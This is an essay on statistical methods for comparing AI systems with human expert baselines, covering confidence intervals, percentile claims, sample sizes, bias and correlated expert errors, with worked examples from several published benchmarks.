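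The students scored 1.80, 1.61, 1.55, 1.29 and 0.89, with a mean of 1.43. GPT-4.1 scored 1.45 and GPT-5 scored 2.10. Leelawat and Griffin fitted a normal distribution to the five human scores, which put GPT-4.1 at the 53rd percentile and GPT-5 at the 98th. They then ran the bootstrap on each source of uncertainty separately and on all three together.

| What the bootstrap redraws | GPT-5, 95% interval (percentile) | GPT-4.1, 95% interval (percentile) |
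|---|---|---|
| People | 93 to 100 | 1 to 82 |
| Questions | 90 to 100 | 34 to 71 |
| AI runs | 96 to 98 | 45 to 61 |
| All three | 86 to 100 | 0 to 91 |

The widths of GPT-4.1's separate intervals are 81, 37 and 16 points. The square root of the sum of their squares is 90.5, almost the same as the width of the combined interval (91). People account for about 80% of the sum of squares. Leelawat and Griffin describe the contributions of people and questions as roughly equal, which is fair for GPT-5 but not for GPT-4.1.

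The combined interval for GPT-4.1 covers almost the whole range of percentiles, so the model could be among the weakest students or better than 90% of them. For GPT-5, Leelawat and Griffin give the 86th percentile as a cautious lower limit, though in their abstract they place the best models in about the top 5%. They call the top 5% "expert" level, but the comparison group was computer science undergraduates, not detectives.

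### Why the 98th percentile is too high

We can recalculate GPT-5's percentile from the five published scores. The published percentiles match a standard deviation calculated by dividing by 5, the number of students, rather than by 4. This standard deviation is 0.315, which puts GPT-5 2.14 standard deviations above the mean. Dividing by 4 gives 0.352 and puts GPT-5 at the 97th percentile.

Both figures treat the mean and standard deviation of five people as if they were those of all such students. A *t*-based prediction allows for the uncertainty in both. It gives the probability that a sixth student from the same population would score below GPT-5:

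(2.10 − 1.43) / (0.352 × √(1 + 1/5)) = 1.74

A *t* distribution with 4 degrees of freedom falls below 1.74 about 92% of the time, so GPT-5 would be expected to beat about 92% of new students, not 98%. The remaining 8% or so who would do better is four times the published estimate.

The lower limit changes much more. If students' scores are normally distributed, an exact 95% interval for GPT-5's percentile starts at about the 63rd before allowing for uncertainty from questions and AI runs, compared with the 93rd in the bootstrap for people alone. Even the bootstrap redraw least favourable to GPT-5, with four copies of the best student and one copy of the weakest, puts the model at about the 91st percentile. A wider range of students could easily put it lower.

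The interval from bootstrapping over questions is probably too narrow as well. The 37 questions come from only 11 stories, and a model that misreads a story may get several questions about it wrong. Resampling whole stories instead of individual questions would account for this.

GPT-5 clearly beats the average student. Its lead is 0.67, with a standard error of 0.16 from the choice of students. Including the standard errors from the choice of questions (0.15) and the AI runs (0.04) gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.1. The data therefore support a claim about the average student much better than a claim about the top 5%.

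### Intervals that don't cover people

The interval around a human score can leave out human sampling error. *HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compared people with 13 embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare meanings. The comparison covered 26 combinations of task and language, with tasks such as classifying the emotion in a message or grouping papers by topic. Two people did each English task, and one person did each non-English task. El Assadi and colleagues report that models fell outside the 95% interval for human performance in 14 of the 26 combinations, and they count those differences as statistically significant. The best model scored higher than the people in 12 of the 14 and lower in two.

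The intervals for the 14 results come from different calculations. Seven of the results are for classifying texts or rating how similar two sentences are, and their intervals depend on the number of texts or sentence pairs. On emotion classification, for example, people scored 45.8% on 48 texts, with an interval of 32.6% to 59.7%, and the best model scored 75.4%. The interval estimates how the same annotators would have done on other texts. Different annotators might all have scored higher or lower, but the interval would be about as wide.

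These intervals also aren't right for comparing a model with the same annotators. The model labelled the same texts, so a difficult sample would probably lower both scores. An interval for the difference between the scores, calculated text by text, would account for this shared effect.

The two human wins are on Arabic sentiment and Arabic sentence similarity, and the human score for each comes from one annotator. On sentiment, the annotator scored 95.0% and the best model 77.5%. The published interval for the human score, 83.5% to 98.6%, accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of 40 texts.

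For the other seven results, which cover clustering and reranking (sorting search results by relevance), El Assadi and colleagues use the range between the two annotators' scores as the interval. This range reflects differences between people, but it is a 50% interval for the population median, not a 95% one. A separate *t* interval for each task would be wide enough to include the best model's score in all seven cases.

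Pooling the spread over the four English tasks of each type gives a more useful answer. The last column of the table shows how far above the human average the best model would have to score for a 95% interval to exclude that average, assuming every score came from a different person.

| Task | Two annotators | Best model | Model's lead | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reranking, Core17 | 83.6, 86.8 | 98.8 | 13.6 | 13.2 |
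| Reranking, News21 | 91.3, 94.1 | 100.0 | 7.3 | 13.2 |
| Reranking, Robust04 | 82.2, 94.8 | 98.8 | 10.3 | 13.2 |
| Reranking, Wikipedia | 75.6, 89.1 | 90.6 | 8.2 | 13.2 |
| Clustering, ArXiv | 35.3, 63.2 | 84.6 | 35.4 | 27.1 |
| Clustering, Reddit | 63.2, 74.4 | 100.0 | 31.2 | 27.1 |
| Clustering, SIB200 | 41.8, 66.3 | 83.3 | 29.3 | 27.1 |

Four of the seven leads remain, one of them only narrowly. Even this count favors the models. The study had only three annotators, all co-authors, so the same people must have worked on several tasks. The best model's score is also the highest of 13, chosen separately for each task, while the human score is an average.

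El Assadi and colleagues are also cautious about the models' leads, but for a different reason. Many of the leads are on tasks where the annotators disagreed with each other, which suggests that the models may have learned arbitrary labels. The two annotators' groupings of the ArXiv papers agreed no more than chance would predict. More annotators would make the human average on such a task more precise, but wouldn't improve the labels.

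### Intervals for the models and a bare line for people

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) had a much larger human sample. It compared AI agents with 9 to 13 qualified biologists on each of three biology tasks relevant to biosecurity, such as programming a laboratory robot to assemble DNA. In the main chart, every model's score has a 95% interval based on ten runs, but the human average is a dashed line with no interval.

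The text gives the information needed to draw a confidence interval. On the robot task, nine biologists averaged 0.20 with a standard error of 0.09, which gives a 95% *t* interval from about 0 to 0.41. On the other two tasks, the intervals are 0.07 to 0.59 and 0.07 to 0.37.

Including the sampling error in the human average rarely changes the result, because most models scored far above that average. Of the 20 model scores that Liu and colleagues report, 19 are still significantly higher. The exception is Claude Sonnet 4 on the robot task. It scored 0.51 with a standard error of 0.14, so its lead of 0.31 has an interval from −0.04 to 0.66.

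The same task shows why even a chart with two sets of error bars isn't enough to judge whether a difference is significant. Qwen3.5 scored 0.57, with an interval of about 0.28 to 0.86, which overlaps the human interval. But the interval for the difference, 0.03 to 0.71, excludes zero. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a significant difference because, when the errors are independent, the standard error of a difference is smaller than the sum of the two separate standard errors.

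All these intervals account for variation among people and AI runs but treat the three tasks as fixed, so they support claims about these tasks, not about biology research in general.

### When a system beats, matches or falls short

With all the relevant sources in one interval for the difference (AI score minus human score), an evaluator can apply explicit tests:

- The system beats the human reference if the whole interval is above zero.
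- It falls short if the whole interval is below zero.
- It matches if the whole interval lies within a margin that the evaluator fixed in advance.
- In all other cases, the result is undecided.

The margin is the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice. The table applies these rules to invented 95% intervals on a scale from 0 to 1, with a margin of 0.10 in either direction.

| Interval for AI minus human | Verdict |
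|---|---|
| 0.04 to 0.30 | Beats |
| −0.06 to 0.08 | Matches |
| −0.35 to −0.12 | Falls short |
| −0.15 to 0.45 | Undecided |
| −0.05 to 0.25 | Undecided, but at most slightly worse |
| 0.02 to 0.08 | Beats, but by less than the margin |

The last row meets two of the definitions, because a difference can be real and still too small to matter. An evaluator should report both facts. (Statisticians often use a 90% interval to test for a match, which keeps the chance of wrongly declaring one at 5% or less.)

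A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that a system matches experts, though it is often mistaken for evidence that it does. In the fourth row, the system could be 0.15 worse than the experts or 0.45 better. If a non-significant difference were enough, evaluators could make almost any system appear to match experts by recruiting fewer of them, since a smaller sample gives a wider interval. Under the definition with a margin, recruiting fewer experts makes a match harder to show, because a wider interval is less likely to fit inside the margin.

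For example, Leelawat and Griffin conclude that GPT-4.1 performed at average human level on the detective test, where it scored 0.02 above the students' mean. The choice of students alone gives that difference an interval of about −0.42 to 0.46, which is nearly as wide as the 0.91 gap between the best and worst students. The result therefore leaves undecided whether GPT-4.1 is at, above or below average human level.

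Medical researchers often test only for non-inferiority, meaning that the AI system is at most slightly worse than people. This requires the lower end of the interval to stay above the negative margin. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification* used a margin of 0.05 in AUC. In a larger comparison, Radboudumc (2019), a Dutch university hospital, reported an AUC of 0.840 for an AI system and an average of 0.814 for 101 radiologists. The interval for the difference was −0.003 to 0.055, so the system was non-inferior, but the study didn't show that it was better than the average radiologist. With a margin of 0.05, the study wouldn't quite establish a match either, because the system might be better by slightly more than 0.05.

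Researchers don't always keep to these definitions. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* calls an AI system's performance "significantly higher" than that of consultant radiologists, but the interval for the difference was −0.01 to 0.05 (*p* = 0.21), so the data don't support that wording. The system did beat the less experienced radiologists, with intervals of 0.02 to 0.11 for senior residents and 0.05 to 0.10 for junior residents.

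Research benchmarks of the usual size can detect a large lead but can rarely establish that a system matches experts. In the nested example with eight tasks and 24 experts, the *t* interval extends 0.20 to either side of the observed difference. Even if the system and the experts had the same average score, the interval would run from −0.20 to 0.20, so a verdict of "matches" would require a margin of at least 0.20.

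## How many experts are needed, and what more experts cannot fix

An evaluator can calculate how many experts a comparison needs before recruiting anyone, using the smallest gap between AI and human performance that would matter and how much performance varies among experts. This calculation accounts only for sampling error. Adding more experts does not reduce the distortion that unfamiliar tools, weak incentives and one-sided recruitment cause in the human baseline.

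### Sample size for one task

The power of a study is its chance of finding a statistically significant gap when a gap of a given size really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. Suppose the evaluator knows the AI score precisely, from many runs. An observed gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. In 80% of studies, the observed gap will be no more than 0.84 standard errors below the true one. For 80% power, the true gap must therefore be at least 1.96 + 0.84, or 2.80, standard errors. Since the standard error is the expert spread divided by the square root of the number of experts,

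experts needed ≈ (2.80 / gap in expert spreads)²

The formula assumes that the evaluator already knows the spread. An evaluator who estimates it from the same scores needs two or three more experts, because the *t* multiplier is larger than 1.96.

| True gap, in expert spreads | Experts needed, spread known | Experts needed, spread estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 | 10 |
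| 0.5 | 32 | 34 |
| 0.25 | 126 | 128 |

If experts' scores have a spread of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, ten experts are enough to detect a lead of 0.23, but detecting a lead half that size takes 34. At TasteVal's average cost per attempt, 34 experts on a single task would cost about $310,000.

A study with three experts would have only an 18% chance of detecting a gap between the AI and the average expert equal to one standard deviation of the experts' scores. For an 80% chance, the gap would have to be 3.3 standard deviations, or 1.6 if the evaluator can take the standard deviation from other tasks. A non-significant result from three experts is therefore very little evidence about whether a gap exists.

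Showing that a system matches experts takes even more people. Suppose a system is exactly as good as the average expert, and the evaluator will accept a difference of up to half a spread in either direction. The evaluator then needs about 44 experts for an 80% chance that the 95% interval lies within that margin.

### One expert on many tasks, or several on few

Most benchmarks aim to estimate an average lead over many tasks. If each attempt comes from a different expert and the error from AI runs is negligible,

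variance of average lead = *G*²/*T* + (expert spread)²/(*T* × *k*)

Here *k* is the number of experts on each of the *T* tasks, and *G* is again the standard deviation of the system's true lead across tasks. For a fixed total of *T* × *k* attempts, the human term is the same however the evaluator divides the attempts between tasks and experts. The task term shrinks only when *T* grows, so one expert per task gives the most precise average if adding tasks requires no extra resources.

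New tasks cost money to design and test. Suppose an evaluator has $240,000 and each attempt costs $10,000. The table uses the values from the earlier examples, 0.20 for *G* and 0.23 for the expert spread.

| Experts per task | Tasks affordable, if free | Standard error | Tasks affordable, at $20,000 each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 0.062 | 8 | 0.108 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.074 | 6 | 0.105 |
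| 4 | 6 | 0.094 | 4 | 0.115 |

If the tasks already exist, a single expert on each is clearly best. If each new task costs as much as two attempts, two experts per task do slightly better than one. In general, the best number is

best *k* = (expert spread / *G*) × √(cost of a task / cost of an attempt)

This gives 1.6 experts per task when a task costs $20,000 and 3.6 when it costs $100,000. Using more experts per task is also worthwhile when the system's true lead is similar on every task, because *G* is then small and extra tasks add little information.

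The calculation depends on the claim. If the claim is only about a fixed set of tasks, the task term disappears, and it is best to divide the attempts evenly among those tasks. If the claim is about one task, all the experts should attempt that task. A design with one expert per task can't provide a best-of-*k* reference, because the best of one attempt is just a random attempt.

### Why some tasks still need two

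With one expert per task, the evaluator can calculate a standard error for the average lead from how much the lead varies between tasks. But the evaluator can't tell how much of that variation comes from the experts, or calculate an interval for any single task without an estimate of the spread from other data. There is also no second attempt to help check whether a surprising score came from an unlucky expert or a badly written task.

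An evaluator can compromise by assigning a second expert to some of the tasks. For example, 24 attempts could cover 16 tasks, with two experts on eight of them. The standard error would be 0.071, compared with 0.062 for 24 tasks with one expert each, but the eight pairs would provide 8 degrees of freedom for estimating the spread between experts on the same task. The evaluator should choose the eight tasks at random before seeing any scores, because choosing tasks with odd first results would exaggerate the spread.

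An additional expert helps most on a task that no human has attempted. METR (2026) estimated the noise at 1.05 log units for a researcher's guess and 0.78 for a successful attempt. With those figures, replacing a guess with one success reduces the variance of the time estimate from 1.10 to 0.61. A second success reduces it to 0.30, and a third only to 0.20. Barry, the METR statistician, counted baseliner times for only about five of the 30 longest tasks, and called the lack of measured times one of the most straightforward limitations of the work. A first success on each of the other 25 or so would improve the data more than further attempts on tasks that already have a success.

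### Google's study of items and raters

The closest published research on this trade-off concerns people who rate things. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) studies how to divide a fixed number of human ratings between more items and more raters per item. Its simulator imitates real datasets, such as social media comments that people had labelled as toxic or not, and generates human ratings and the outputs of two AI models. Model A answers exactly as people do, while model B mixes in random noise, so A is better by construction. The researchers then looked for the smallest number of ratings at which a statistical test detects A's advantage.

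They tried totals of 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 raters per item. The table compares two of their measures. Accuracy measures whether a model's most common answer matches the most common human answer. Total variation measures how closely the distribution of the model's answers matches the distribution of human answers.

| Dataset | Accuracy: ratings needed | Best raters per item | Total variation: ratings needed | Best raters per item |
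|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive content | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 answers | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 answers | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

For accuracy, one or two raters per item are best on four of the five datasets. The fifth dataset has 12 possible answers. In separate simulations where some answers were more common than others, the best number of raters rose from 1 with two possible answers to 80 with twelve, presumably because one person's choice from a long list is a poor predictor of the most common choice.

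In Google's summary, *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) write that the usual three to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. They add that around 1,000 ratings can be enough if the evaluator divides them well, and that adding items helps more than adding raters when the goal is to match the majority vote. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) likewise found that rating *n* documents once each gave more stable results than rating *n*/2 documents twice each.

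An evaluator of research ability shouldn't copy the advice to use more than ten people per item. A rating takes little time, whereas 1,000 attempts at TasteVal's price would cost about $9 million. When people judge whether a comment is offensive, their range of opinion is part of what a model should reproduce, but when they attempt a research task with an objective score, the differences between them mostly make the average harder to estimate. The simulated test also compares two models against the same people, and doesn't test whether either model is better than those people.

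Many tasks with one person each work well for estimating an average lead, as they do for measuring accuracy. A percentile claim is more like total variation. It depends on the whole distribution of human scores, so it needs many people on the same task.

The study also treated every rating as independent, although most raters judge many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) corrected this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* by resampling whole raters. On the chatbot dataset, where all 123 raters judged all 350 conversations, the *p*-value for accuracy with 5,000 ratings rose from 0.019 to 0.045. On the toxic comments, each group of raters had judged the same 20 comments, and allowing for this raised the number of ratings needed for accuracy from 500 to 2,500. The same problem arises in research benchmarks when a few experts each attempt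 several tasks.

### Checks that cost almost nothing

An evaluator who can't afford more experts can still show readers how much the result depends on which experts took part. The most useful step is to publish every attempt, including failures, with an anonymous code for each person. Readers can then calculate the spread in results, apply a different reference and pool the data with other studies.

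The evaluator can also recalculate the result leaving out one expert at a time, which means removing that expert's results from every task they attempted. In Leelawat and Griffin's detective test, GPT-4.1 scored 1.45, just above the five students' average of 1.43. Without the weakest student, the average rises to 1.56, above GPT-4.1's score. GPT-5 scored 2.10 and stays ahead whichever student is left out.

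Removing one expert at a time can show that a result is fragile, but not that it is reliable. In the example with experts at 0.35, 0.50 and 0.80, a system scoring 0.85 beats the average whichever expert is removed, yet the *t* interval for the average of all three includes 0.85. The check can't show what a stronger expert outside the sample would have scored.

The evaluator needs to assume a spread among experts and state it. With a lead of 0.30 over three experts, the result is significant at the 5% level if the true expert spread is below 0.30 × √3/1.96, or 0.27. A report could give that limit alongside the spread found in earlier studies, so readers can judge whether the result is significant. This works even with a single expert, where the limit would be 0.15.

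Kwa and colleagues tested how much noise in human task times affects METR's forecast of when AI systems would reach a one-month time horizon. They multiplied each task's length by a random factor drawn from the observed variation in human times, recalculated the forecast, and repeated this 10,000 times. METR reports that the added noise hardly changed the results. But the noise was independent from task to task, so the test can't detect an error that affects all the long tasks together.

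When METR excluded the tasks whose content is public, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12.0 hours to 7.2. Its improvement over its predecessor on the public tasks came almost entirely from RE-Bench, which contributes only five tasks to the suite. METR thought these scores were legitimate, but RE-Bench takes its pass marks from the average score of a few people who worked for about eight hours. If those people were weak, the low pass marks on a handful of tasks could add hours to a model's horizon.

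### Errors that stay the same size

Bias is the error that would remain if the evaluator recruited an unlimited number of people in the same way. Suppose an evaluator makes a claim about all specialists in a field, but those who accept the work score 0.10 lower than the field's average. The evaluator knows that the expert spread is 0.23.

| Experts | Standard error | Typical total error | How often the 95% interval contains the field's true average |
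|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.133 | 0.17 | 88% |
| 10 | 0.073 | 0.12 | 72% |
| 30 | 0.042 | 0.11 | 34% |
| 100 | 0.023 | 0.10 | under 1% |

The total error is the square root of the squared bias plus the squared standard error. It falls as the sample grows, but never below the bias of 0.10. The interval also narrows around the wrong value. It is wide enough with three experts to mask most of the bias, but with 100 it almost always excludes the true value.

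METR's data contain several biases, not all in the same direction. Most of its baseliners attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and they had about five years of relevant experience on average. They were a strong group by that standard, but they took many times longer than the maintainers on issues from METR's own repositories. On one issue, a maintainer finished in 20 minutes with full marks, while a baseliner took 113 minutes and scored 0.25 out of 1. AI systems' success on these issues was consistent with the baseliners' times but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore recommends interpreting a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelance contractor two hours.

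Some of the measured time is overhead. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Across tasks, people spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to forward a network port. In RE-Bench, by contrast, people could use AI tools, which may have raised their scores.

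With more contractors, an evaluator could measure these effects more precisely but not remove them. Reducing a bias requires changing the conditions, for instance by giving people paid time to learn the tools before the timed work starts. A small second sample can show how large the bias is. Five repository issues were enough for METR to detect the effect of familiarity with the code, because that effect was far larger than the usual variation between people.

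### The attempts that failed

METR's task lengths come only from people who succeeded. Kwa and colleagues explain that estimating how the success rate on each task rises with time would have taken many more attempts. They also wanted to exclude failures that had no bearing on how hard a task is for an AI system, such as when people lacked the expertise or gave up for unclear reasons (perhaps boredom or an interruption). METR paid bonuses for success and speed, so someone who got stuck could expect to earn more by making a quick guess or moving on.

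Leaving out the failures makes long tasks look shorter than they are, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a task's true length is eight hours, people's times vary by METR's 0.78 log units, and everyone who hasn't finished after eight hours gives up. Half the people succeed, and the geometric mean of their times is 4.3 hours. With 100 successes, the 95% interval would run from 3.9 to 4.7 hours, so even a very large study would give a precise estimate of about half the true length. If everyone who hadn't finished gave up after four hours, the measured length would be only 2.6 hours.

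The evaluator could instead assume that each person who failed would have needed more time than they spent. In this example, that would give the correct eight hours, because half the people would need longer. But it would overestimate the length if many people quit for reasons unrelated to the task. Recording why each person stopped and paying for time spent instead of for quick successes would both help an evaluator choose between the two methods.

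The failures also make it possible to calculate a time horizon for the baseliners. Kwa and colleagues would have expected around eight hours, because METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. The measured horizon was about 1.5 hours, shorter than the 110 minutes of OpenAI's o3, the best model in the paper. Kwa and colleagues consider the human figure artificially low because so many failures seemed to result from the payment scheme, so they didn't conclude that o3 had overtaken skilled professionals.

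The forum analysis that compared models with people at each task length relied on these success rates. METR's fitted curve gives the baseliners only a 22% chance of success on a 16-hour task. If better-motivated people would succeed 50% of the time, the estimated date when models overtake people on tasks of any length moves from early to late 2026.

### When experts make the same mistakes

Additional experts also help less when their errors are correlated. If every pair of experts has the same correlation *ρ*, dividing their number *n* by the design effect gives the number of independent experts who would carry as much information:

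effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) gives an example from A/B tests, in which companies show two versions of a web page to different visitors to see which sells more. Fifteen people with at least two years' experience of such tests predicted the winner in each of 50 pairs of pages. Their judgements had a correlation of 0.54, so the effective number of experts is 15/(1 + 14 × 0.54), or about 1.8. Adding more similar experts could never raise the effective number above 1/0.54, or about 1.9.

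The experts were right 48.5% of the time, no better than guessing. A majority vote of all fifteen got 24 of the 50 pairs right. Dooskin attributes this to a shared folk theory about which designs should win. The result comes from a company's research on its own product, and the experts were making predictions rather than doing research tasks, so the value of 0.54 may not apply elsewhere.

Experts can agree because they share an error or because they are all right. Fifteen experts who all knew the right answers would agree perfectly, and under the formula they would again count as one expert. Here we can attribute the agreement to shared error only because the experts' answers didn't match the outcomes.

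An error that experts share damages a human reference when evaluators use the experts to measure something else, such as the quality of a research proposal or how long a task takes. Several researchers in one organisation may all underestimate a task for the same reason, and averaging their guesses won't reveal the error. If the aim is instead to find out how well practitioners predict A/B tests, a mistaken belief that the whole profession holds is part of the answer, and a sample of practitioners ought to include it.

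Recruits also provide less information when they have more in common with each other than with the rest of the field. Suppose scores within a research group have a correlation of 0.54. Twelve experts from one group would provide as much information as 1.7 independent experts. Three from each of four unrelated groups would provide as much as 5.8 independent experts, and one from each of twelve unrelated groups would provide as much as twelve. Recruiting from more groups takes some extra effort but no extra attempts.

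### Two excellent experts or twenty ordinary ones

There is a good case for an evaluator with a limited budget to find two outstanding researchers and ignore the sample size. Large numbers don't make up for missing expertise, as Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. More than 420 people without specialist knowledge answered questions from several benchmarks. Individuals were right 43.5% of the time, and majority voting raised this only to 49.9%, while a small AI model, GPT-5-mini, scored 68.9%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, voting raised human accuracy from 9.5% to 12.5%. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues warn that the results could look very different with experts.

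Suppose a claim is about excellent researchers, and two of them are chosen at random as the experts. Their mean has a standard error of 0.71 standard deviations. The mean of twenty ordinary researchers has a standard error of only 0.22 standard deviations, but it is also biased by the difference between the two populations' means. The two excellent researchers give the smaller typical error if that difference exceeds √(1/2 − 1/20), or 0.67 standard deviations.

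METR's maintainers pass this test easily. They were at least five times as fast as the baseliners, a difference of at least 1.6 log units, or about 2.1 spreads. Two maintainers would be far more informative than any number of contractors for a claim about people who know the code, but they would give a badly biased reference for a claim about newly hired engineers.

The case is weaker in practice because the evaluator has to identify excellent experts before seeing their scores. Reputation is an imperfect guide to performance on a particular task, and evaluators tend to find such people through their own contacts, so the two experts may share methods and blind spots. Two scores also give almost no information about how much excellent researchers' scores vary. Even if both experts are as good as hoped, the *t* interval for the average excellent researcher's score extends nine observed standard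 deviations on either side of their mean.

An evaluator should decide who counts as an expert before deciding how many to recruit, but this doesn't justify stopping at two. A budget that covers twenty attempts by ordinary participants may cover eight or ten by people in the target population, even if they charge twice as much. An evaluator who can get only two such people could report their results separately, alongside the average of a larger, less specialised group. Readers could then see whether an AI system beats both groups or only the weaker one.
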